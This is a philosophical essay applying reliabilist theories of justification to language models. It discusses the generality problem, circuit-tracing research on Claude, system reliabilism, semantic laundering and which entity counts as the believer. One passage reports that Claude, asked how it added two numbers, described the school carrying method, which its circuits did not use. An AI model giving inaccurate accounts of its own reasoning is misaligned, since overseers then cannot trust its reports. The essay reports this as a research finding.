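Suppose a process counts as reliable if its success rate is at least 0.9, and that the model was guessing when it answered "Rome" to Bob's question about Italy. The same computation is then an instance of both "the model answering", which has a success rate of 0.95, and "guessing", which has a success rate of 0.59. The belief is justified if the first is the relevant process and unjustified if the second is.

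The broad grouping also makes each belief depend on questions that have nothing to do with it. If the model recalls a share *r* of its answers and guesses the rest, its overall success rate is

0.99*r* + 0.59(1 − *r*) = 0.59 + 0.40*r*.

This reaches 0.9 only when *r* is at least 0.775. If Bob's test had included more obscure provinces, so that the model recalled 700 answers and guessed 300, the overall rate would have been 0.87. Even the recalled answers would then have been unjustified, although recall was no less reliable.

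The narrower grouping can be narrowed again. Suppose the model guesses by naming the largest city it associates with the place. This works for Italy but fails for Australia, where it gives "Sydney". All 59 correct guesses concern places whose largest city is the capital. "Guessing about a place whose largest city is its capital" therefore has a success rate of 1, and Bob's "Rome" is justified after all.

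### Same problem, same procedure, same architecture

James Beebe proposed a solution in 2004 that looks at how a system processes information. He drew on the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a full explanation of such a system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. As Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, explain, Beebe held that a type of process can determine whether a belief is justified only if all its members

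- solve the same type of information-processing problem,
- use the same procedure, or algorithm, to solve it, and
- share the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same set of basic cognitive capacities.

Beebe left out the physical parts because physically different systems can carry out the same process. Two copies of ChatAI running on different kinds of chip would therefore use the same processes, while Alice and ChatAI probably would not, since their basic capacities differ. In the invented example, Beebe's conditions rule out "the model answering" as the process to measure because it combines two procedures.

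They do not rule out "guessing on a Wednesday", whose members also share a problem, a procedure and an architecture. Beebe removed irrelevant details of this kind with a statistical test. A feature F matters to a type T when

P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T).

An investigator keeps dividing a type of process until no further division changes the probability that the resulting belief is true. The relevant type is the broadest one that can't be divided in a way that changes this probability. Bright light affects the reliability of vision, so it becomes part of the type, but the day of the week does not.

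Dutant and Olsson proved that this test fails whenever it gives a result. If a type of process has produced both true and false beliefs, the investigator can group the cases that produced true ones. The probability of a true belief in that group is 1, which differs from the probability in the whole type, so she has to divide the type. She can stop only when the beliefs in each group are all true or all false. If 59 of 100 guesses are true, the test splits "guessing" into 59 perfectly reliable cases and 41 perfectly unreliable ones. It therefore counts every true belief as justified and every false one as unjustified, which makes a lucky guess as justified as an expert's correct judgement.

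Ignoring small differences in success rate does not solve this problem. If a type contains both true and false beliefs, separating out the less common kind produces a group whose success rate differs from the original by at least 0.5. For example, ChatAI's guesses have a success rate of 0.59, but the 41 false ones, taken separately, have a success rate of 0.

Another repair would exclude features that someone can identify only by checking whether the belief is true. Dutant and Olsson replied with a careless version of Smith, who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. He is right much more often when there are maples nearby, and one can find out whether there are without checking his beliefs. The statistical test would therefore count his belief as reliable in a maple grove, though he is no better at identifying trees there. It would also count ChatAI's guesses as reliable when the capital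 is the largest city, because that match is a fact about geography that perfectly predicts which guesses are right.

Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, accepted the proof but defended the general approach. In his version, an investigator may divide a type only if the smaller type has a narrower problem, procedure or architecture. True and false guesses use the same procedure on the same problem, so they belong to one type, with a success rate of 0.59. This restriction blocks the proof and also prevents investigators from dividing a type by day of the week.

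It also seems to exclude lighting, though lighting clearly affects how reliable vision is. Kampa answered that a problem is partly defined by its inputs, and that a person's surroundings affect those inputs, so seeing in good light can count as solving a different problem from seeing in poor light. But the name "Italy" is a different input from the name "Australia", so his account needs a limit on how finely it divides inputs. Without that limit, questions about places whose largest city is the capital could become a separate problem, and the guess about Rome would again count as reliable.

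Dutant and Olsson also questioned whether a process solves only one problem. Smith might be identifying a species, identifying that particular tree, or finding out whether there are maples nearby. Similarly, one could describe ChatAI as naming Italy's capital, answering a geography question, or predicting the next token. If Beebe assumes that one description is correct, he assumes part of the answer he was supposed to give.

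### Lyons's algorithms and parameters

In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons also classifies processes by procedure, but without a statistical test. He uses "algorithm" to mean a step-by-step way of turning inputs into outputs. For example, someone can multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a large table, adding one number repeatedly, or using the method taught at school. All three give the same products, but they are different algorithms and so different processes.

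An algorithm alone defines the process type too broadly, because a person may use the same one when sober and when drunk. Lyons therefore adds *parameters*, general psychological variables that affect processing in a lawlike way, such as attention, mood, the contrast of an image on the retina and the strength of a feeling of knowing. The relevant process type is the complete algorithm together with the values of all the parameters that affect it. If several algorithms contribute to a belief, the type includes all of them.

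Lyons describes the resulting types as "far removed from the typings of folk psychology". When he looks at a cat, the process is something like "recognising natural objects by sight, with this much contrast, this image size and this distribution of attention", rather than "seeing a cat". If he is right, everyday names for processes, such as "remembering" and "guessing", are too coarse even for judging Alice. The word "belief" is unaffected, and Lyons still uses it for what these processes produce.

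Lyons's account also needs a limit on how narrow a type can be. Otherwise "recognising dogs" and "recognising cats" would be separate processes because their inputs and outputs differ. He holds that algorithms are separate only if their mechanisms are. If no injury could remove the ability to recognise dogs without also removing the ability to recognise cats, a single algorithm does both. Similarly, a difference in parameters requires a psychological law, so "seeing cows on Tuesdays" does not count as a separate process, since there is presumably no law about it.

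Suppose a birdwatcher uses one algorithm for every bird but, without knowing it, is much better with some species than with others. If no parameter differs, Lyons has to say that all her identifications are equally justified, which some other reliabilists reject. He replies that someone who "multiplies" two numbers by adding them will correctly answer that 2 × 2 is 4, but the belief is unjustified because the method is bad. Lyons thinks we should treat the birdwatcher's identifications of the species she is better with in the same way. He adds that real differences between species often involve parameters, as when someone checks seven features to identify a blue jay and only two to identify a crow.

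Lyons's reply seems right about ChatAI's guess. Naming the largest city is a poor way to find capitals, even when the question is about Italy. On his account, the model's belief about Rome is unjustified if it came from this rule and justified if it came from recall. This result is sensible, but an evaluator can reach it only by finding out which algorithm the network used.

### Tracing a two-step answer

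In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the internal processes that produce the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in a language model often takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes its activity hard to interpret. They therefore trained a replacement model that approximates the original using 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in a companion paper, where they applied it to an 18-layer language model.

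For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph showing how active features affected one another and the output. They removed features that contributed little and grouped the rest by hand. Since the graph described the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude. They tested it by suppressing or activating the features in Claude, and finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

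When prompted to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin".

The interventions supported this. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that prompt Claude to name a capital, and Claude then named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not have given that answer.

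The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route. On Lyons's account, the relevant process includes both routes, because both helped to cause the answer, and the weight of each is a parameter. An evaluator should therefore measure how often the two routes together lead to true answers. Testing the two-step route alone would give the reliability of a process that did not produce this answer by itself.

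The same experiment also challenges Lyons's limit on narrow types. He could reasonably guess that no injury would remove a person's ability to recognize dogs but spare their ability to recognize cats. In Claude, however, the researchers could suppress the Texas features and activate the California ones while the features for naming a capital kept working. If an engineer can remove one state's capital and leave the others intact, each fact may count as having its own mechanism, and therefore its own algorithm. The algorithm for Texas would produce only the answer "Austin" and would always be right. If the engineer instead classifies the process by the features that all the states share, it covers many capitals and can have an informative success rate. The experiment provides evidence about both parts of the circuit but does not establish which part should define the process.

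### Addition and familiar names

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude also combined routes when it added 36 and 59. One route estimated the size of the sum. Another found its last digit, using features that work like entries in a table, such as one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. An evaluator who relied on that description would have measured the reliability of an algorithm Claude hadn't used.

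The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no explicit addition. In one, the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The right year, 1995, is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

An evaluator could therefore describe the process that produced "1995" as adding last digits or as dating a journal volume. The addition might be almost perfect while the dating was poor, because the model also has to recognise that it needs to add and find the right numbers. Lindsey and colleagues left open how it does this. Lyons would include all these steps, since they all helped to produce the answer. This seems right, because even accurate addition won't reliably give the correct date if the model adds the wrong numbers.

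*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes an experiment that bears on the difference between recalling and guessing. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude did not recognise the name and said that it could not find a record of him. Features that lead to this kind of refusal appeared to be active by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed them, and Claude answered "Basketball".

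The researchers then activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin. Claude named a sport, apparently at random, and one of its answers was chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes used words that suggested uncertainty. So the model has internal states that affect whether it answers, and these states can be active when it has no answer to recall. They resemble the feeling of knowing, which Lyons lists as a parameter. An engineer could measure these features on each of ChatAI's 1,000 questions and check whether they separate recalled answers from guesses.

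She should not expect a clean separation. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far more than those features vary in ordinary use, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. More generally, their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The other prompts may have involved processes that the method can't detect or that have no simple description. A component analysis based on the successes could therefore make the model's reasoning look more orderly than it is.

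### Later circuit work

By 2026, researchers had found the two-step route in other models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced it in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the network's own neurons instead of learned features. Small groups of neurons carried out steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing them changed the answer. In a separate grammar test, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Because the two-step route also appears without a replacement model, it is less likely to be an artefact of one.

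People still interpreted the graphs, as *ADAG* (2026) points out, and others might have grouped the components differently. *ADAG* used software to group and describe the components of the same circuit, but the researchers set the number of groups at 64. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping. On 100 two-step questions to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the annotating model found the intermediate state or country in 97. It missed existing features in two of the other cases, and in the third the simplified graph contained none. Suppressing the groups it found made Gemma's right answer less probable, and amplifying them made it more probable, even on questions Gemma had been getting wrong.

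Patel and colleagues' method still involves human judgement, as their instructions to the language model show. They told the model to consider the prompt when choosing how fine the groups should be. For the question about Dallas, it might merge the neighbouring southern states into one group but keep Texas separate. This makes a graph easier to read, but the boundaries between groups then depend partly on what the reader wants to explain. On arithmetic, the method produced groups too coarse to show the structure that earlier researchers had found.

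*MicroLens* (2026) traced the two-step route through the layers of Gemma-3-4B with two "lenses", tools for reading words from a network's intermediate activations. At the word "Dallas", one lens typically detected Texas from about layer 7 and the other only from layer 22. Someone using only the second lens would have placed the first step much too late. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" again produced "Sacramento".

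In most of its errors on these questions, the model completed only the first step. It answered "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa, and "Switzerland" to a similar question about Zurich. An evaluator has to decide whether such answers count against the two-step process. They lower its success rate if she counts every attempt, but most of them are excluded if she counts only the cases in which the model completed both steps. The second option resembles the mistake that Dutant and Olsson found in Beebe's test, because it defines the process partly by its success. It seems better to count every attempt, as we would for a student who often forgets the last step of a calculation.

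### What an evaluator still has to choose

AI systems make some of this easier. Psychologists mostly have to infer which algorithm a person used from errors and reaction times, but an engineer can change a single feature and run the same weights on thousands more questions. Where tracing works, she can sort the answers by the procedure that produced them. This gives her a principled reason to reject "the model answering" as the relevant process in the invented example, because it combines two procedures that she can tell apart and test separately.

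She cannot tell from her evidence which science should classify the process. Lyons uses the categories of cognitive psychology, and acknowledges that he chose them over, for example, those of neuroscience because of his interest in justification. Dutant and Olsson doubt that psychology deserves this privilege. For people, we can at least borrow from an established psychology. Researchers who study networks are still choosing between neurons and learned features, and they have few agreed laws for determining which variables count as parameters. In this respect, the problem is harder for ChatAI than for Alice.

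The engineer also has to choose the range of questions. Lyons treats this as a separate problem, since his account covers which process to assess but not where it has to be reliable. The choice can change the result. In the invented example, ChatAI's guessing rule scored 0.59 because the capital was the largest city in 59 of the 100 places on which it guessed. If that had been true of 95, the same rule, running on the same circuit, would have passed the 0.9 threshold.

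Someone measuring the model's reliability might use the questions that people actually ask it, which would measure how often its users will get a true answer, or give every country, state and province equal weight, which would better measure its accuracy across geography as a whole. Once she has chosen a range of questions, a process and a threshold for reliability, whether the process is reliable is a matter of fact, as a naturalist account requires. But a reliabilist who says that the model's belief is *justified* also has to explain why those choices are the right ones, and a complete map of the model's circuits would not explain that.

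## Whether a reliable part makes the whole system justified

Suppose the engineer has made these choices, and the part of ChatAI that produced its answer easily passes her threshold. Many philosophers would still hesitate to call the resulting belief justified, because they can describe people who seem to have no right to their beliefs even though those beliefs come from an excellent source.

### Norman and Mr. Truetemp

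The best-known example comes from Laurence BonJour (1980), and Palermos (2021) builds a theory of justification around it in *System Reliabilism and basic beliefs*. Norman is a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable about certain subjects under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence for or against the possibility of such a power or his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence for or against this either.

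In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants a tiny device in Mr. Truetemp's head without telling him. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it, which he accepts without wondering where they come from. He correctly thinks that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp does not *know* the temperature, because he has no idea whether his thoughts about it are correct. Philosophers have since used the case against reliabilism about justification as well.

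The argument from each case has two premises: a reliable process produced the belief, and the belief is unjustified. If both are true, reliability is not sufficient for justification. Truetemp's case is closer to ChatAI's, since a search engine is also a device that someone else built and connected, and the model may accept whatever the search engine returns.

### How reliabilists reply

Some reliabilists think Norman's belief is justified. They can argue that most of us have good reason to think clairvoyance is impossible, and that we may be judging Norman by what we know rather than by what he knows. They can also point out that Goldman wanted to count the beliefs of animals and young children as justified. But Norman is an adult who could ask himself why he suddenly has an opinion about the President, and Palermos notes that most externalists have accepted the case as a fair challenge.

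Other reliabilists appeal to defeaters. This works well for some of the variations that Ernest Sosa lists in his essay *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, such as a clairvoyant who has plenty of evidence that he lacks the power. Thinking about that evidence would have led him to drop the belief, so Goldman's condition on available processes already counts it as unjustified. Norman's case is harder because he has no such evidence. Goldman argued in 1986 that Norman should have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed that earlier hunches had been right. Andrew Moon argued in 2018 that we can't really imagine Norman without a defeater of some kind. Palermos objects that this amounts to refusing to discuss BonJour's example.

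His objection is even stronger for machines. It is hard to imagine a man with no background views about clairvoyance, but an engineer could build a network whose weights and prompt contain nothing about the reliability of its search tool.

Harmen Ghijsen proposed in 2016 that a belief is unjustified if the believer has an error-catching system that would have blocked the belief had it been working properly. Palermos replies by imagining a version of Norman who inherited his clairvoyance through natural selection. This Norman's error-catching system would have evolved alongside his clairvoyance and would let its outputs through. The system would be working properly when it let through his belief about the President, so Ghijsen's condition would not make that belief unjustified.

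A reliabilist can also restrict which reliable processes justify beliefs. Goldman suggests that people judge beliefs against a mental list of approved processes, which does not include clairvoyance, but this may explain only people's reactions to Norman, not whether his belief is justified. Requiring proper function may not help with Truetemp, because the surgeon designed the device to produce true beliefs and it is working as designed.

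### Reliability as an ability of the believer

Virtue reliabilists require the source of a belief to be one of the believer's own abilities. Sosa defined an intellectual virtue in terms of an environment E, a field of propositions F and conditions C. Someone has the virtue if, because of her inner nature, the following is true of her:

if she were in E, and in C with respect to a proposition in F, she would most likely be right about it.

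For example, Alice can tell the colours and shapes (F) of objects she sees at arm's length in good light (C) on the surface of the Earth (E). Anna, the demon's victim, has the same ability relative to our environment but not relative to hers. Sosa used this to explain why her beliefs seem justified even though they are false.

Norman's clairvoyance could satisfy this definition too. Sosa therefore distinguished *apt* beliefs, which come from an intellectual virtue, from *justified* ones, which cohere with the believer's wider view of things. Apt belief is enough for what he called animal knowledge, while reflective knowledge also requires justification. Norman's belief may be apt, but it is unjustified because it does not fit into his view of himself and his powers. The disagreement with Goldman is partly about words, since what Goldman called justification is closer to Sosa's aptness.

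Coherence alone is not enough for justification either. Sosa imagined demons choosing a victim's beliefs at random. The beliefs happen to be coherent, and they even include an account of why they are reliable. Sosa thought something was still wrong with this victim. A model's fluent explanation of why it trusts a search result could be defective in a similar way, as Claude's explanation of how it added numbers was.

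Sosa also judged abilities relative to a group, normally humanity. He required that the believer not be grossly worse than the group's other members at finding the truth in the relevant field. It is unclear which group ChatAI belongs to. It would do well at naming capitals compared with people, but might do badly compared with programs that look the answers up in an atlas.

John Greco's version requires a reliable process to be integrated into the believer's cognitive system. Two signs of integration he mentioned are that the process produces many beliefs that connect with the believer's other beliefs, and that the beliefs it produces respond to evidence against them. He and Daniel Breyer later described a Norman who lacks our evidence against clairvoyance and would override such evidence if he met it, but whose clairvoyance is well integrated with his other dispositions. They thought this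 Norman knows where the President is and that his power is much like our sight. Palermos disagrees, because people who overrode all evidence against what they saw could not tell when their eyes misled them.

### Palermos's system reliabilism

Palermos argues that the absence of defeaters may show only that a belief is *blameless*. Norman's clairvoyance is not connected to his sight, hearing or memory, so nothing he sees, hears or remembers could ever count against it. Alice, however, can check her sight against touch. If she sees a cup, reaches for it and feels nothing, she concludes that there is no cup. If she does feel one, her belief has survived a check that it could have failed, and Palermos calls such a belief epistemically *responsible*.

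On his theory, a belief is justified if and only if

- a reliable process produced it,
- that process interacts, in both directions, with other parts of the believer's cognitive system, and
- none of the believer's other mental states defeats it.

Alice does not need to know anything about these checks, so the theory remains externalist. Palermos supports it with findings from psychology. When people combine information from several senses, they give each sense a weight that closely matches how precise it currently is. A feeling that something is hard to process also prompts them to think more slowly and carefully.

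Palermos's second condition seems too weak for his purpose, because two processes can affect each other without either being able to correct the other. A monitor that rejected beliefs at random would interact with the process it monitored, but passing its checks would be no evidence that a belief was true. His argument requires that the system can reject a part's outputs when they are *false*.

### Two ways of using a search result

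An engineer could test for this ability by choosing questions on which the system has other relevant information, either in its weights or in the prompt. She replaces a part's true outputs with false ones and counts how often the system rejects them. Then she restores the true outputs and counts how often it rejects those. The part is integrated in the relevant sense if the system rejects the false outputs much more often than the true ones.

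Suppose two hypothetical versions of ChatAI use the same search tool, which correctly answers 950 of 1,000 questions about capitals. Version A copies the tool's result into its answer. Version B compares the result with other pages and with the network's own unaided answer, and declines to answer when they conflict badly. It rejects 40 of the 50 false results and 20 of the 950 true ones.

| Version | Answers given | Right | Success rate | False results rejected |
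|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 950 | 0.95 | 0 of 50 |
| B | 940 | 930 | 0.99 | 40 of 50 |

When Bob asks about Italy, both versions find the same page and answer "Rome". If the engineer changes the result to "Milan", version A answers "Milan" and version B declines to answer. If the answers express beliefs, Palermos's theory with the stronger condition counts only version B's belief about Rome as justified.

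But version B is also more reliable, so this comparison does not show that integration matters in its own right. If version A gets a better tool, one that is right 99 percent of the time, the two versions become equally reliable, and Goldman's theory treats their beliefs about Rome alike. His defenders could add that if we still prefer version B, we do so because it would stay accurate if the tool broke down, which is just reliability over a wider range of conditions. They could explain our unease about Norman in the same way, since BonJour made him reliable only under certain conditions, and outside them he would presumably go on believing whatever came to him.

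This explanation works only if the unease disappears when we suppose that Norman's power could never fail. For some people it will. Those who still think his belief is unjustified need a condition that does not reduce to reliability, and integration is one candidate.

The result of the test also depends on the question. Version B can reject "Milan" because its weights favour "Rome". It could not reject a plausible but false report of this morning's temperature in Rome, though it might reject a report of 104 degrees in January. Similarly, if Truetemp, while shivering, would distrust the thought that it is 104 degrees, his thoughts about the temperature are at least partly open to correction, even though he has never heard of the device.

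### Semantic laundering

Developers can build something like version A without meaning to. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, point out that some of the "tools" in agent software are language models. An agent might ask a "risk expert" to assess a task, where the expert is another model and the software records its guess as it would a sensor reading. Romanchuk and Bondar call it *semantic laundering* when a weakly supported claim comes to count as well supported merely by passing through a trusted interface. They recommend that developers label each tool as an observer, a computation or a generator of claims, and never treat a generator's output as an observation.

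Their basic point is right. Passing the word "Rome" from one program to another does not make it any more likely to be true. Goldman would agree, because on his theory justification depends on the reliability of the tool rather than the label on its output.

Romanchuk and Bondar also claim to prove that, in agent software of this kind, circular justification is inevitable however good the models are. In their argument, an agent makes a claim, a second model comments on it, and the software uses the comment to decide how far to trust the claim. They conclude that the claim gets its status from something the "same epistemic process" produced. But they assume only that the software *treats* the two outputs alike, which does not mean that the same process produced both. One witness can support another even if a court treats their statements alike.

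A simple calculation shows what a second model can add. Suppose that two models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, whichever answer is right, and that their errors are independent. They are both right 81 percent of the time and both wrong 1 percent of the time. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

If the second model only repeats the first, their agreement leaves the probability at 0.90. Models trained on much the same text will probably share some errors, which would put the probability between these figures. Romanchuk and Bondar present no experiments that would show where it falls.

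They also hold that even an ideal language model could not provide observations, because the quality of whatever generates a claim does not affect the claim's standing. This assumes, without argument, that reliabilism is false. It is also not always clear which tools provide observations. A search engine may accurately report the contents of a web page about Italy, but another language model may have written the page.

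### Persons and their parts

The accounts above describe parts as reliable and believers as justified. In 1969, Daniel Dennett drew a related distinction between personal-level explanations, which cite what people feel, think and do, and subpersonal explanations, which cite events in their nervous systems. When Alice pulls her hand off a hot stove, the personal-level explanation is that it hurts. The subpersonal explanation is that signals in her nerves made her arm move, though none of her nerves is in pain.

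In 2003, the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused many neuroscientists of confusing a part with the whole. They argued that it makes no sense to say that a brain, or part of one, believes or decides something, and they called this mistake the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, they held that we ascribe beliefs to living creatures because of how those creatures behave, and that a brain does not behave in the relevant ways.

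Dennett agreed that only whole people have beliefs in the full sense, but he thought scientists could usefully ascribe simpler, belief-like states to parts of the brain to explain how a person can believe anything. Ascribing the same property to a part and a whole is also not always a fallacy, since a wooden table may have wooden legs. To show that belief is different, Bennett and Hacker need their claims about how we use the word "believes".

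Their charge applies to an engineer who says that ChatAI's circuit for retrieving capitals *is justified in believing* that Rome is the capital of Italy, but not to one who says that *ChatAI* is justified because the circuit is reliable. Similarly, muscles can explain how Alice walks even though the muscles themselves don't walk. Goldman, Sosa and Palermos all give explanations of this kind. The engineer still has to be careful with names such as "known-answer feature", which do not mean that the feature knows an answer.

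Bennett and Hacker would presumably also object to calling ChatAI justified, because it is not a living creature. They would be objecting to the claim that ChatAI has beliefs at all, not to explaining a whole by its parts. But anyone who gives such an explanation needs to say what the whole is.

### Which entity is the believer

Alice is obviously the one who holds her beliefs, but with ChatAI the believer might be the weights, one running conversation, the assistant character that Bob seems to be talking to, or the whole agent with its tools and stored memory.

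A language model's weights do nothing on their own. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Murray Shanahan thinks it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a "bare-bones" language model, but misleading to say that something completely passive has beliefs. Once developers add software that selects words and takes turns with a user, the system has behaviour, which Shanahan thinks brings it a little closer to the kind of thing that "belief" normally describes.

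Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, tries to identify the entity a user talks to in a conversation with a language model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarises Chalmers's reasons for rejecting several candidates. The model is only a set of numbers, which can't compute anything until hardware runs them. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since each machine serves many users and one conversation can move between machines. A *virtual instance* is a running copy of the model that different machines implement over time. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* uses Chalmers's example of an Amazon shopping cart to defend the reality of such things. The cart is a single cart even though computers around the world implement it.

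Software can also switch to another model mid-conversation, apparently without replacing the entity that Bob is talking to. Chalmers therefore favours the *thread*, a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the previous one. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) instead defends virtual instances, and accepts that a conversation may then involve several minds, one for each model.

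What counts as the believer affects which beliefs are open to correction. Suppose a standard model accepts a bad search result, and the software then switches to a reasoning model that can detect the error. The thread can correct its own mistake if it is the believer, but if each virtual instance is a separate believer, the one that made the mistake could not have detected it.

Jonathan Birch denies that a single interlocutor is present throughout a conversation with an LLM. In passages that *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* quotes, he notes that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might process successive steps of the conversation, and he compares the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor may read a full transcript of the earlier appointments, but this does not make them the same doctor.

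Birch was writing about consciousness, but his comparison also helps with justification. On Goldman's view of memory, a doctor who examined a patient last year may still be justified in her conclusion after forgetting the details. A new doctor who reads that conclusion in the notes is relying on someone else's word. If ChatAI is a new believer at every step, its earlier answers are testimony, and its justification depends on how it handles them. If the thread is a single believer, rereading the conversation is more like remembering.

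Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that the character has the mental states and the language model only simulates the character. In a related Twitter debate, described in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, Chalmers claimed that Claude does not role-play the assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, who led the circuit research on Claude, asked what the model is doing, if so, when it continues a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says that he was born in 1917.

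If the characters a model plays are believers, one set of weights can produce several of them. The assistant might believe that Rome is the capital of Italy while the confused tourist in Bob's comic scene believes that it is Milan, assuming such a brief character can have beliefs. An engineer would then have to measure how reliable a circuit is when it produces the *assistant's* answers, because its record in comic scenes would not count toward whether the assistant's beliefs are justified.

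The largest candidate for the believer is the agent with its tools and memory. Suppose a program outside the network compares search results and removes the bad ones. The network alone can't reject a bad result, so it fails the test for integration, but the agent passes. Whether the belief about Rome is justified may then depend on where the engineer draws the boundary. Palermos emphasizes interaction, which suggests including whatever parts correct one another. But Bob may correct ChatAI's mistakes too, and he is surely not part of the believer, so interaction can't be the only criterion.

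### Quasi-belief

Chalmers leaves open whether threads have beliefs. According to *interpretivism*, a system believes a proposition if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes it. Most philosophers think belief requires more, so Chalmers uses this definition for a new term, *quasi-belief*. If ChatAI answers "Rome" however Bob words his question, and its travel advice fits that answer, it quasi-believes that Rome is the capital, whether or not it also believes it.

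Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". His example is a Roomba robot vacuum, which quasi-believes that an apartment has a certain layout because it follows its map as it moves around. Congdon objects that the term covers too much, since even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to learn about its user. He also points out that telling a model to play a villain can immediately reverse its quasi-beliefs, and he prefers to speak of predictions that depend on context. This second objection is weaker, because an actor's statements also change with the role, and a careful interpreter takes the role into account before ascribing beliefs to the actor.

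The engineer could apply reliabilism to quasi-beliefs and so avoid the dispute about whether ChatAI really believes anything. She would ask whether a reliable process produced the quasi-belief and whether the rest of the system could have corrected it. The Roomba may pass both tests if its map is usually accurate and it updates the map when it bumps into an unmapped chair. Yet few people would say that it is justified in believing that the hallway is clear. If she wants to call ChatAI justified about Rome but not the Roomba about the hallway, she has to find a further condition that only ChatAI meets.

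## Whether justification requires reasons, access to them or consciousness

ChatAI, unlike the Roomba, can give reasons. If Bob asks why it answered "Rome", it may reply that the Italian parliament sits there. Many philosophers think that justification requires reasons, and some add that the believer must be able to recognise them, or must be conscious. But ChatAI might give the same reply even if it had picked "Rome" only because Bob suggested it, so its ability to produce a good reason does not show that it answered for that reason.

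### Holding a belief because of its grounds

Carla has excellent evidence that Rome is the capital of Italy, but she believes it because the name sounds grand. A critic could argue that language models are often in her position:

1. A belief is justified only if the believer holds it because of good grounds.
2. The grounds that a language model gives for its answers often did not produce them.
3. So many of its beliefs are unjustified, even when they are true and the grounds it gives are good.

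Philosophers generally accept something like the first premise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. They disagree about what "because" means in it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) describes a tempting causal answer, on which a belief rests on a reason if and only if the reason is at least part of what causes or sustains the belief. Some philosophers require only that the reason originally caused the belief, so a belief can still rest on a reason the believer has forgotten.

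A case from Alvin Plantinga shows that causing a belief is not enough to be a reason for it. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, spills tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief about his leg but is not a reason for it. In 2012 Kevin McCain proposed that only direct causes of a belief can be reasons for it. This excludes the belief about Sylvia, which affects the belief about the leg only through the spilled tea and the pain.

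It is hard to say which causes in a neural network are direct. In the circuit that led Claude from Dallas to Austin, the Texas features look like a direct cause of the answer if an engineer describes the circuit in a few large steps. If she describes it layer by layer, they are an indirect cause, because further computation lies between them and the output. McCain's account therefore needs a specified level of description, just as reliabilism does.

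John Turri's 2011 account seems easier to apply. He holds that a person believes something for a reason if the way the reason causes the belief shows one of their cognitive traits, such as a habit of drawing a certain kind of inference. Seeing Sylvia and then believing that one's leg hurts shows no such habit. An engineer can look for such a habit in ChatAI by giving it many prompts in which the same kind of evidence supports different conclusions.

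### Finding out what an answer rests on

When Bob pastes in the encyclopedia article and suggests Rome, ChatAI's answer of "Rome" could be based on the article, his suggestion or what the model retained from training. The engineer can separate these possible bases by changing the article and the suggestion independently.

| Article names | Bob suggests | Answer if it follows the article | If it follows Bob | If it follows training |
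|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| Rome | Milan | Rome | Milan | Rome |
| Milan | Rome | Milan | Rome | Rome |

Bob's original prompt is the first row, which can't distinguish the three explanations. The other two rows can if she reads them together.

She has to change what the article says, not just delete the article. Suppose a long prompt makes the software switch to a larger model, which then recalls "Rome" from its own weights. Deleting the article might change the answer even though the answer isn't based on the article, just as the belief about the leg isn't based on seeing Sylvia. Replacing "Rome" with "Milan" throughout is a better test, though a model that repeats the most frequent city name would also pass. She could rule this out with an article that mentions Rome twenty times and states once that the capital has moved to Milan.

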